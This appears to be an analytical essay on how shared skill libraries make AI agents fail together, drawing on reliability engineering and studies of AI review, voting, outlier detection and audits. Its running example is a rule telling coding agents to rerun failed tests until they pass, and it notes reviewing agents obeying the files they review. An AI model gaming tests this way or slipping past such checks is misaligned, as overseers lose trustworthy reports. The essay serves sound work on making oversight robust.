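*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) shows that the same training can make models agree for both good and bad reasons. The paper compares ten language models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Post-training raised the share of applicants whom all the models rejected from 5.6% to 17.3%. Much of the new agreement probably came from models getting better at matching skills and degrees to jobs. But post-trained models were also 3.6% less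 likely to call back older applicants, and this bias appeared in eight of the ten.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from real employers, using 4.2 million job applications screened by one vendor, pymetrics. Among people who applied for ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. An applicant would need to apply for 25 positions to bring the chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. By contrast, in an earlier study of 83,000 applications to large American firms, rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce.

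Models from the same vendor still differed considerably. In a simulation where everyone applied for every position, each applicant passed at least one model. All these studies concern models, training data or vendors. They make it plausible that shared text would also produce shared failures, but they do not measure the effect of shared text.

### The case for monoculture

Raghavan later co-wrote a detailed defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). The paper first disputes the claim that monoculture shuts more people out of work. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will end up without one, whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. Even when firms share a ranking, the second firm may hire someone the first rejected, because the first firm's choice is no longer available. With three candidates, two firms and random rankings, each candidate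 has a one-in-three chance of missing out whether the rankings are shared or separate.

Hedden and Raghavan also question whether separate rankings are as good as their supporters assume. Models in which separate rankings do better, including Kleinberg and Raghavan's, treat the rankings' errors as independent. But recruiters share prejudices, such as a preference for attractive candidates, and separately built algorithms learn from overlapping data, so the choice may be between one set of errors and several similar sets.

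A single algorithm can contain as much information as many, because a developer can build it as an ensemble, which combines many judgments into one. Hedden and Raghavan simulated hiring from a pool of 1,000 candidates. Firms that all used the average of many rankings made the best hires, and firms with separate rankings did almost as well. Firms that shared one ordinary ranking did somewhat worse.

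Competition may also limit the damage. If every other firm relies on the same ranking, a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom that ranking overlooks. Hedden and Raghavan cite a result that firms' total welfare will be at least half of the best possible when they can choose freely between shared and independent methods. They add that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when one algorithm determines the outcome than when many interact.

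The objection Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously is the loss of independent search. They prove that people who pool everything they learn and always choose what looks best are more likely, over a long enough period, to be wrong about which of two options is better than people in separate groups are. But they think deliberate experiments or small differences between users could often solve this problem.

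### Which arguments apply to shared skills

The argument about jobs does not apply to most work that agents do with skills. When one candidate loses a job, another gets it, but when every agent misses the same bug, no other bug gets fixed in its place. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that their argument relies on this feature of hiring. Every film festival could give its acting prize to the same person, for example.

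Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem depends on competition. In their model, the second firm suffers because the first has taken the top name on the list. The theorem is therefore more relevant to agents that bid for the same contracts or try to book the same appointments than to agents repairing different programs. The example of the 90% skill covers cases without competition, but only when one success is enough for the group.

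The objection about independence is correct, and it can reverse the conclusion. The 4% figure for joint failure without the skill assumes that the agents make mistakes independently. If both agents run on the same base model and always make the same mistakes, they will both fail 20% of the time without the skill and 10% with it. Sharing the skill then helps even when one success is enough. With these success rates, sharing makes joint failure more common only if the agents would otherwise both fail less than 10% of the time. A common library is therefore riskier for a company that uses different models for different agents than for one that uses the same model everywhere.

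Competition probably protects users of skills less than it protects employers, since most users gain nothing from being different. Language models may also fail to differ when they would gain from it. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes an experiment by Ballestero, Hosseini, Khanna and Shorrer in which models kept making similar choices even when the payoffs rewarded being different, while people adjusted. The paper's own study of freight markets offers some support for the opposite view. Its language models agreed strongly on the first day, but whether they continued to agree depended on how the market worked, including how prices and capacity responded.

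A skill is easier to change than a vendor's ranking, because users can edit it, ignore it or combine it with others. People edit copied skills very little, but agents often recover from a skill's flaws. Models that assume agents with the same skill make identical decisions will therefore overstate the harm from sharing it, though it is unclear by how much.

Combining entries is the most promising idea to carry over. With a combined skill for failed tests, an agent could rerun the test, read the error log and run the test in isolation, then compare the results. This would take more time and tokens, but it would keep three methods in use. Many shared stores instead keep only the procedure with the best score. ShareMem, for instance, reduced one group's pool to a single lesson. Such a library resembles Hedden and Raghavan's ordinary shared ranking more than their ensemble.

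Many agents following one skill are no substitute for several methods. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines whether one dataset can produce several accurate models that rarely fail together. It can when mistakes come from random choices during training, because repeated runs will make different mistakes. But if the data contain no examples of a rare group, every model may fail that group, and repeated training on the same data will not help. Skills may have a similar limit. If agents misread an ambiguous instruction in different ways, a second agent may catch the first one's error, but if the skill never mentions intermittent bugs, a second agent that relies on it will probably miss them too.

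The best argument for a shared store is that one correction, such as deleting the rerun rule, can reach everyone. This is true of a library that a company manages centrally, but much less so of public skills, which people copy and rarely update.

Someone also has to notice that a correction is needed, and uniformity can make this harder. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models' errors seemed almost uncorrelated. With no other models for comparison, the analysis attributed their shared mistakes to the difficulty of the questions. The correlation appeared once the researchers added models from other companies. Similarly, a firm whose coding agents all rerun failed tests might wrongly conclude that the bugs reaching its customers were unusually hard to catch, because it had no agents that investigated the first failure to compare them with.

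## How a shared cause changes the odds of joint failure

Suppose a company has 1,000 agents that each do one job a day, and each job has a 1% chance of failure. The company should expect an average of ten failures a day whether or not the failures are correlated, but correlation changes how much the daily count varies. If the failures are independent, the daily count has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3, so most days have between 7 and 13 failures. If one shared cause makes all the agents fail together, there are no failures on 99% of days and 1,000 on the other 1%.

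The rerun rule could produce the all-or-nothing pattern. Suppose the 1,000 agents maintain different programs that all use the same open-source library, and 1% of the library's updates contain an intermittent bug. If every agent reruns failed tests until they pass, 99 updates in 100 cause no trouble, and the other one breaks all 1,000 programs at once.

Even a weak correlation matters in a large group. Let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the agents always fail together. For n agents that each fail with probability p, the variance of the number of failures is

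np(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 agents and a ρ of only 0.01, the standard deviation of daily failures is about 10, compared with about 3 if the agents fail independently. A day with 30 failures is then about two standard deviations above the average, instead of more than six.

Adding agents does not remove this spread. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove a related result in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. When agents share a base model, the average loss in the worst cases has a floor that remains however many agents there are. Their numbers are only illustrative, and they do not establish how high the floor is in practice. A skill that every agent follows could create the same kind of floor.

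### When a share of failures has one cause

Reliability engineers have studied this problem since the 1970s, especially in nuclear power, where three backup systems are of little use if one mistake disables all of them. Their most common tool is the beta-factor model, which Fleming introduced in 1975. As Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, it divides each component's failures into two parts. A share β comes from a cause that hits every component at once, and the rest are independent. If each of three components fails with probability p, then

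chance that all three fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)³

With p = 1% and β = 10%, the shared part is 0.001 and the independent part is less than one in a million. All three components therefore fail together about one time in a thousand, compared with one in a million if every failure were independent. With ten components, the chance that all fail would still be about one in a thousand, because extra components reduce only the independent part.

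A common-cause failure needs both a root cause and a coupling factor, which is something that exposes several components to that cause. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) defines common-cause failures in software the same way. Rausand and Lundteigen's examples of coupling factors include "same software" and "same procedures". For the rerun rule, the root cause is an instruction to accept any pass, and the coupling factor is the library that gives this instruction to every agent. Correcting the rule removes the root cause, while splitting the library removes the coupling but may leave the rule in some of the new libraries.

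Engineers often set β with a checklist. The one in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives values from 0.5% to 5% for units that process signals and 1% to 10% for sensors and the devices that act on those signals. An older checklist by Humphreys gives values from 0.1% to 30% and puts more weight on procedures than on any of its seven other factors. Moving from the best to the worst rating on procedures alone adds six percentage points to β. These values come from expert judgement about industrial equipment, so they don't show what β should be for agents, but they do suggest that engineers have long worried about shared procedures.

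In the beta-factor model, the shared cause also disables every component, which is too pessimistic for agents. Suppose each of three agents has a 30% chance of failing when a skill's flaw comes up, the highest rate that Fan and colleagues found for any model, and that the agents then fail independently. For the flaw to make each agent fail in 0.1% of tasks, as before, it must come up in 0.33% of tasks. All three agents then fail together in about one task in ten thousand, which is a tenth of the beta-factor estimate but still a hundred times the rate if all failures were independent.

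### What correlated checks are worth

Sometimes a company averages several judgements, for example by having ten agents score a code change for risk. Averaging cancels independent errors but leaves shared ones. Suppose the error in each score has variance σ², and the errors in any two scores have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of n scores is made up of n variances, each σ², and n(n − 1) covariances, each ρσ². Dividing by n² gives

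variance of the average = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The average of m independent scores would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent checks that would be just as precise:

effective number of checks = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ and never passes it.

| Checks | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
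| 10 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Ceiling | 10 | 5 | 2 |

The formula treats every pair of checks as equally correlated, so it doesn't show how much a different kind of check can add. Suppose five agents that follow the rerun rule score a change, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5. Together they are equivalent to 1.67 independent agents. Adding a sixth agent with the same rule raises this to 1.71, while adding one that reads the error logs instead, and whose errors are unrelated to the others', raises it to 2.25.

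The effective number also gives a poor estimate of the chance that every check fails. In the beta-factor example, any two of the three components have a correlation of about 0.1, so the three are worth 2.5 independent ones. If each independent component failed 1% of the time, the probability of all 2.5 failing would be 0.01 to the power of 2.5, or one in 100,000. The actual probability was one in 1,000, so a company that used the effective number to estimate how often all its checks miss a bug would underestimate it by a factor of 100.

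### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Failures can coincide even when nobody shares anything. In N-version programming, a method from the 1970s, separate teams write versions of the same program, and the system uses the majority output. Supporters hoped that programs written by teams who never spoke to each other would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this hope was probably mistaken.

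For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on x. This is the difficulty of the input. Two separately written programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Suppose two programs are developed separately, and define an input's difficulty as the probability that a program developed this way fails on it. The probability that both programs fail on a randomly chosen input is the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of difficulty across inputs. If their failures were independent, the probability would be the squared average alone. The programs therefore fail together more often than they would under independence, unless every input is equally hard and the variance is zero.

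Suppose two programs can fail only on the same hard 10% of inputs, and each independently fails on 10% of those. Each program then fails on 1% of inputs overall, and both fail on 0.1 × 0.1², or one input in a thousand. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on one in ten thousand, so outcome homogenization, the ratio of these two rates, is 10. When one program fails, the input must be a hard one, so the chance that the other also fails rises from 1% to 10%.

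This example has almost the same correlation between pairs as the beta-factor example, but very different odds that three programs fail together.

| Each fails 1% of the time | Correlation between two | Two both fail | Three all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% of inputs are hard | 0.09 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| β = 10% | 0.10 | about 1 in 900 | 1 in 1,000 |

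For a similar reason, Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation could capture the problem. They also calculated that a system would need 17 versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if the versions failed independently. The calculation used a hypothetical pattern of difficulty that they thought was realistic.

If over half of all programs fail on an input, adding more versions to a majority vote makes a wrong result more likely. Intermittent bugs can have the same effect on votes among agents. Suppose a bug makes a test fail in 30% of runs and each agent runs the test once, so each misses the bug 70% of the time. A majority vote of three agents misses it 78% of the time, and a vote of five misses it 84% of the time. If one failed run is enough to stop a code change, three agents miss the bug 34% of the time and five miss it 17% of the time.

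The rerun rule makes agents more likely to miss the bug in these hard cases. Suppose 5% of changes contain such a bug and the agents catch every other kind. Without the rule, each agent misses a bug in 3.5% of changes, and all five miss it in 0.84%. With the rule and no limit on reruns, both rates rise to 5%. The rule therefore raises the average agent's miss rate by less than half but makes it about six times as likely that all five miss a bug.

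Outside testing, retrying can be a good way to cope with faults. A customer is better off, for example, if a payment goes through on the second attempt. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites a study of Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. The second copy got past 82% of software-caused failures, because many faults appear only when the machine is in a particular state.

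### Methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every team works in the same general way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use different methods, so that an input can be hard for one method and easy for another. If methods A and B have difficulties θ_A and θ_B, then

chance that both fail = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

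The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. If A fails only on one tenth of inputs and B only on a separate tenth, they never fail together, however often each fails within its own tenth. Joint failure is therefore less likely than if they failed independently.

One coding agent might rerun failed tests while another reads the code to find places where two parts of the program change the same data at once. The second agent could find an intermittent bug without running anything, but might overlook an arithmetic mistake that a test would reveal. Using both agents would protect the company better than using two agents that share a method.

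It is hard to predict how much more reliable a pair of programs will be if they are written with different methods. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. Two methods usually share some hard cases, and if the second method is much less reliable, the pair can be less reliable than two programs written with the better method. Littlewood and Miller's results are clearest for systems that need only one version to succeed, and they found no simple rule for majority votes among three versions.

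A shared library adds something that neither model includes, because both assume that nothing unpredictable affects the two teams together. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures*, add such influences, for example a correction to the specification that goes to every team. The chance that both programs fail then has three parts:

chance that both fail = product of the averages + covariance across inputs + average covariance from shared influences

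Hard tasks and a common base model would make agents' failures covary across inputs, and a shared skill store would add a separate source of joint failure. Suppose half of the available skills for failed tests tell the agent to rerun the test, and the other half tell it to investigate. Agents with the first kind of skill always miss intermittent bugs, while agents with the second kind miss 20% of them. Each agent misses 60% on average, however the company assigns the skills. If two agents get separate skills at random, both miss a bug 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). If the company picks one skill at random for both, they both miss it 52% of the time, which is the average of 100% for the rerun skill and 4% (0.2 × 0.2) for the investigation skill.

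Salako and Strigini prove that, for two otherwise identical processes, replacing one shared influence with two separate ones of the same quality never makes joint failure more likely on average. But removing the influence without replacing it can increase the risk. If agents without any skill missed 80% of these bugs, both would miss a given bug 64% of the time, and even the randomly chosen shared skill would be an improvement. Boeing similarly decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner because keeping the teams apart would have limited the conversations between software and system engineers that help catch mistakes in the requirements.

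### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million new cases and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

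Six of the 27 program versions in Knight and Leveson's experiment never failed, and the average version failed on 0.07% of cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two cases, eight versions failed at once. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities, so attending the same university does not explain them.

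Four of the students' versions made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each version, but it made more than one version fail on the same case only eight times. Another mistake, in checking whether three points lie on a line, caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version also failed on all 37 of those cases.

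Using several versions still helped. Knight and Leveson later reported that groups of three versions failed on 0.004% of cases on average, about a seventeenth of the rate for single versions. If the versions had failed independently, the groups would have been several hundred times more reliable than single versions. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini add that reliability varied a lot around these averages, and that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

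Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading supporter of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that it used a casual process, classroom programmers and too little testing, and that a more rigorous method would have prevented most of the faults. In one of their own studies, the team removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

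In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA studies that published failure rates, though they conceded that one of those studies may have used unusually hard tests. They also pointed out that counting identical faults does not test independence, since unrelated mistakes can make two programs fail on the same input. None of the UCLA studies had tested independence statistically. A later NASA-led team, which included one of the critics, tested for independence in an experiment with 20 programs and also found that failures were not independent.

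The evidence favours Knight and Leveson on independence, but the size of the effect is less certain. Their programs were at most about a thousand lines long, most of the students had little work experience, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had studied. The question has become practical again because language models make extra versions easy to produce. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started to experiment with generating many versions from one specification. If the agents writing those versions all read the same skill, they will work less independently than Knight and Leveson's students did.

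### Estimating β and ρ for a real library

Researchers could rarely measure how hard a particular input was for ordinary software, because they would have needed many separately written programs to run on it. This is much easier with agents, because a company can run the same agent on the same task fifty times and count the failures. The company would need tasks with known answers, such as code changes with planted bugs, and would have to run the same agents on them in several conditions.

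| Condition | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| No library | Joint failures from hard tasks and a common base model |
| Separate libraries of similar quality | Joint failures when agents have skills but do not share them |
| One shared library | The extra joint failures that come from sharing |
| The shared library with a suspect skill repaired | The failures that this skill causes |

To estimate ρ for two agents that each fail on a share p of tasks, the company would count the share J on which both fail and calculate

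ρ = (J − p²) / (p(1 − p))

The store's contribution is the difference between ρ with shared libraries and ρ with separate ones. The company would have to repeat the comparison with several libraries, because any one of them might be unusually good or bad. Estimating β also requires finding the cause of each failure. The company could count the failures that disappear when someone repairs the skill, as Fan and colleagues did, and then check whether the other agents failed on the same tasks for the same reason. It should also record how often agents open the skill and follow it, since the beta-factor model assumes they all do.

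Measuring joint failures takes many tasks when failures are rare. If each agent fails 1% of the time and ρ is 0.1, two agents fail together on about one task in 900, so observing 100 joint failures would take about 92,000 tasks. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment could justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. Planting bugs makes failures more common, so the test needs fewer tasks, but the company must then estimate how often such bugs occur in its real work. It would also have to repeat the measurements when the library changes.

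Ordinary work records can miss the failures that matter most. Knight and Leveson noted that two earlier experiments had assumed an output was correct whenever two versions agreed, so errors common to both could have gone unnoticed. A company that looked for disagreements between its coding agents could likewise miss errors caused by the rerun rule if all the agents followed it.

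## Why checks that count on independent failures stop working

Nobody at a large company can read everything its agents do, so the company might have a second agent review each piece of work, ask several agents to vote on it, compare agents with their peers to find outliers, or audit a sample. Each of these checks saves effort by assuming some kind of independence, so one flawed skill in a shared library can undermine them all.

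### A second agent's review

A review is useful to the extent that the reviewer is right when the worker is wrong. If a coding agent and its reviewer each miss 10% of bugs, 1% of bugs get past both if their misses are independent, but 10% do if they miss the same bugs.

*QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving mathematical theorems, separates two of the reasons reviewers and workers can share mistakes. If one session both writes and checks a proof, the model tends to accept arguments it has just made. The developers' earliest attempts avoided this by checking proofs in a separate call to the model, but the same model still often overlooked subtle flaws in its own proofs.

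*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a different model makes a better reviewer. Models reviewed 30 pieces of work, including code and tutorials, with five planted errors in each. Two fresh reviews by the model that had written the work together found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of these with a review by another company's model raised the figure to 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The records of the same-model reviews also lack the model's raw output.

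Song lists four kinds of independence. The reviewer should run on a different model, should not be subordinate to the worker, and should not have seen the conversation that produced the work or reviewed the same work before. A reviewer could meet all four conditions and still load the rerun rule, since none of them concerns which skills it reads. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a separate reviewer may receive the same misleading documentation as the author. It recommends that reviewers inspect the changes and run checks themselves.

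Suppose the first agent's log shows a test that failed twice and then passed. A reviewer without the rerun rule might ask why it failed, but one with the rule will see an agent that followed the company's procedure correctly. It might run the test again, but if the test fails, it will keep rerunning it until it passes. Two models from different companies then agree that the change is safe, but their agreement is almost no evidence that it is, because both followed the same rule.

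A related problem arises when a reviewer relies on the worker's own evidence. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a model that checked an agent's ranking against the agent's own record of its work. The agent had got the ranking wrong, but the reviewing model gave it a near-perfect score of 0.9998. A stronger model judged that case correctly, but on a database recovery task both models approved work after checking it against the agent's own repaired database. Stronger reviewers avoid some of these errors, but they also need independent evidence.

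Review can still be valuable. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that a separate critic consistently improved coding agents' results on two benchmarks. In two of its examples, the critic tested a case the agent had overlooked and gave the agent a failure it could reproduce. A critic with the rerun rule could do the same for an arithmetic mistake, which causes a failure on every run. The shared rule makes the critic ineffective mainly against intermittent bugs, so a company could see its reviewer catch many mistakes and reasonably conclude that review was working.

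### When the reviewer loads the file under review

A company could review the skill itself before any agent uses it. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examined 2,870 proposed changes to agents' instruction files, including skills, in popular GitHub repositories. Every proposal had drawn at least one comment from someone other than its author, but about 72% of the changes received no comment that assessed the instructions. Reviewers often discussed the accompanying code and ignored the instructions.

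The researchers then gave three reviewing agents the full repositories. People had raised 1,912 concerns, of which the best agent found 3.9% and the worst 1.3%. Together, the three found 6.9%. The scoring was strict, and an agent got no credit for a good point that no person had made, so these figures probably understate how useful the reviews were. Still, Yang and colleagues cite a benchmark on ordinary code where single tools find 20% to 32% of the concerns.

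The agents did especially badly at judging whether an instruction belonged in the file, including whether it was useful, justified and in the right place. The best agent raised 8 of the 370 concerns of this kind, or about 2%. This weakness would make the rerun rule harder to catch, because the rule is clearly written and its steps work as described, even though nobody should follow it.

The results were poor partly because a reviewing agent loads the repository's instruction files when it starts work, including the file it is supposed to assess. In several cases, the agents obeyed the rules they were reviewing. Lack of effort also mattered, since about a third of the reviews by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, were under 600 characters. The study does not compare reviewers with and without a shared library, but it is the closest evidence so far on overseers that read the same store as the agents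 they check.

An overseer can also write to the store. *Viva La Vida* (2026) reports that a verifier in a system searching for mathematical proofs contaminated the system's memory, with no attacker involved. If a reviewer approves the rerun rule and the system saves its approval as a lesson, later reviewers start with what looks like a precedent.

### A majority vote

The usual argument for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. If each voter is right more often than not and their votes are independent, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows.

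*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. The table gives results for the main set of 1,000 questions.

| Measure | If the models voted independently | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
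| Accuracy of the majority | about 94% | 72.0% |
| Questions that all nine got wrong | fewer than 1 | 51 |
| Accuracy when all nine agreed | 99.99% | 90.9% |

The best single model scored 71.8%, so the other eight added almost nothing, and on two other question sets the best model beat the panel. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones by the formula for the effective number of checks. Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, but they closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and independent voting. People disagree on many of the questions, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. Votes on whether code works might be less correlated.

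*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways agents can come to agree on a mistake. In "conformity bias", agents reinforce one another's errors. In "monoculture collapse", agents built on similar models have the same weaknesses. Preventing voters from seeing each other's answers helps against conformity bias, but not against errors in a skill they all read before voting.

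Suppose again that 5% of code changes contain an intermittent bug, and that five agents voting without the rerun rule all miss it 17% of the time. If they always approve a good change, then by Bayes' rule,

chance of a bug after five approvals = (0.05 × 0.17) / (0.05 × 0.17 + 0.95) ≈ 0.9%

Five approvals therefore reduce the chance of a bug from 5% to about 0.9%. With the rerun rule, all five agents approve every change, so the chance of a bug after their vote is still 5%. The unanimous votes make the record look better than before, but they give no information about whether a change has a bug.

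Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that correlated failure can look just like genuine agreement, and suggests treating unanimity as a possible warning sign, especially in ambiguous or unfamiliar cases. That advice is harder to apply to routine work. Even with the rerun rule, 95% of the unanimous approvals in this example are correct, so flagging every unanimous vote would mostly raise false alarms.

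### How similar are different models' mistakes?

Using models from several companies is the obvious way to make reviewers and voters more independent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much this helps. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the researchers adjusted for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

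The score is 0 if two models agree as often as expected from their accuracy. It counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and adjusts for each model's confidence.

Nine models then judged other models' written answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the smaller Qwen 41%.

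Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The models are now old, and the researchers could not show that similarity caused the judges' bias. But the trend suggests that better models will not automatically be better at checking each other.

Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, so the judge counted a wrong answer as correct whenever both models had made the same mistake. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, particularly those from the judge's own company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge marks a correct answer wrong when its own answer is wrong. Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions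 that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

A November 2026 study examined whether models also share errors internally. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 models from five families on whether fixed claims were true. They used each model's stated answer and also trained probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. They call it false agreement when two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

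false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Probes that read the models' internal activity reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims, but only because they were more accurate than the models' answers. The probes' errors were at least as correlated (ρ = 0.28) as the errors in the answers (ρ = 0.25).

Pairing models from different families reduced ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement rose slightly. The formula shows why the benefit is small. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but lowering each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

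Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked models about opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they share at least one mistake. But models that accept the false claim and reject the true one do not contradict themselves, so this test misses them. Agents that follow the rerun rule are consistent in the same way.

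*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges of agents' work. On average, their errors overlapped by 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding, so combining these judges should catch mistakes that any one of them would miss. But a 20% overlap can still be more than chance would produce. If two judges were each wrong on 15% of items independently, both would be wrong on only about 8% of the items that either got wrong.

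The models in these studies did not read from a common skill library, so the results are a baseline and don't show how much correlation a shared library adds. This baseline changes the earlier example, in which a skill raised each agent's success rate from 80% to 90% but also raised joint failure from 4% to 10%. The 4% figure assumed that the agents' errors were independent without the skill. If those errors already had a correlation of 0.36, both agents would fail 9.8% of the time without the skill. Sharing it would then halve each agent's error rate but leave joint failure almost unchanged.

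### Looking for the odd one out

A company that doesn't know what normal behaviour looks like can still look for agents that differ from the rest. *Scalable Anomaly Detection in Large Homogenous Populations* (2013) states the assumption behind this approach, that only a few systems behave differently from the majority. The method works well for finding one faulty aircraft in a fleet, but it cannot find a fault that every aircraft has.

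The method can fail well before a flaw reaches everyone. Suppose a company flags any agent whose number of test reruns is more than k standard deviations above the average. Of its n agents, F follow the rerun rule and rerun tests ten times a week, while the others never do. The average is 10F/n, and the standard deviation is 10√(F(n − F))/n. An agent with the rule exceeds the threshold only if

10 − 10F/n > k × 10√(F(n − F))/n

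which simplifies to F < n/(1 + k²). With 100 agents and a threshold of two standard deviations, the limit is 20. If 19 agents have the rule, the company flags all 19. If one more adopts it, the company flags none of them, because together they have raised both the average and the spread. *BE-CTDE* (2026), a paper on groups of learning agents, proves that a test of this kind can never flag more than a limited share of a group at once, whatever the pattern of scores. When all the agents behave identically, there is no spread and nothing to flag.

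If the company also looks for unusually low numbers, the comparison eventually flags the wrong agents. Once at least 81 of the 100 agents have the rule, the remaining agents stand out because they do not rerun tests. They probably take longer to finish too, since they investigate failures. A manager might see them as slow agents that ignore the standard procedure, and install the rerun rule on them as well.

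Comparing agents with the median instead of the average would help while fewer than half had the rule. After that, the median agent would also be following it, and no comparison within the group can show that the whole group is wrong.

### Auditing a sample

An audit examines a few agents closely and uses the results to judge the rest. Suppose a company has 1,000 coding agents, and each misbehaves on 1% of days, for example by releasing a change with a bug that it should have caught. The company inspects 50 agents on one day. If the agents misbehave independently, the chance of finding at least one case is

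1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

Now suppose one shared condition, such as the earlier example's faulty update to their shared library, makes every agent misbehave on the same 1% of days. If the auditors arrive on any other day, all 50 agents look fine. The chance of finding a case is 1%, and inspecting more agents on the same day does not increase it.

| Agents inspected on one day | Chance of finding a case if agents misbehave independently | Chance if one shared condition triggers them all |
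|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 1% |
| 200 | 87% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 1% |

Auditors who inspect 50 agents find half a case on average, whether failures are independent or shared. But when failures are shared, they usually find nothing and occasionally find 50 cases at once. If they inspected 50 agents every day, they would wait an average of two and a half days for the first independent case and 100 days for the first shared one. By the time they found the shared one, all 1,000 agents would have released the bug.

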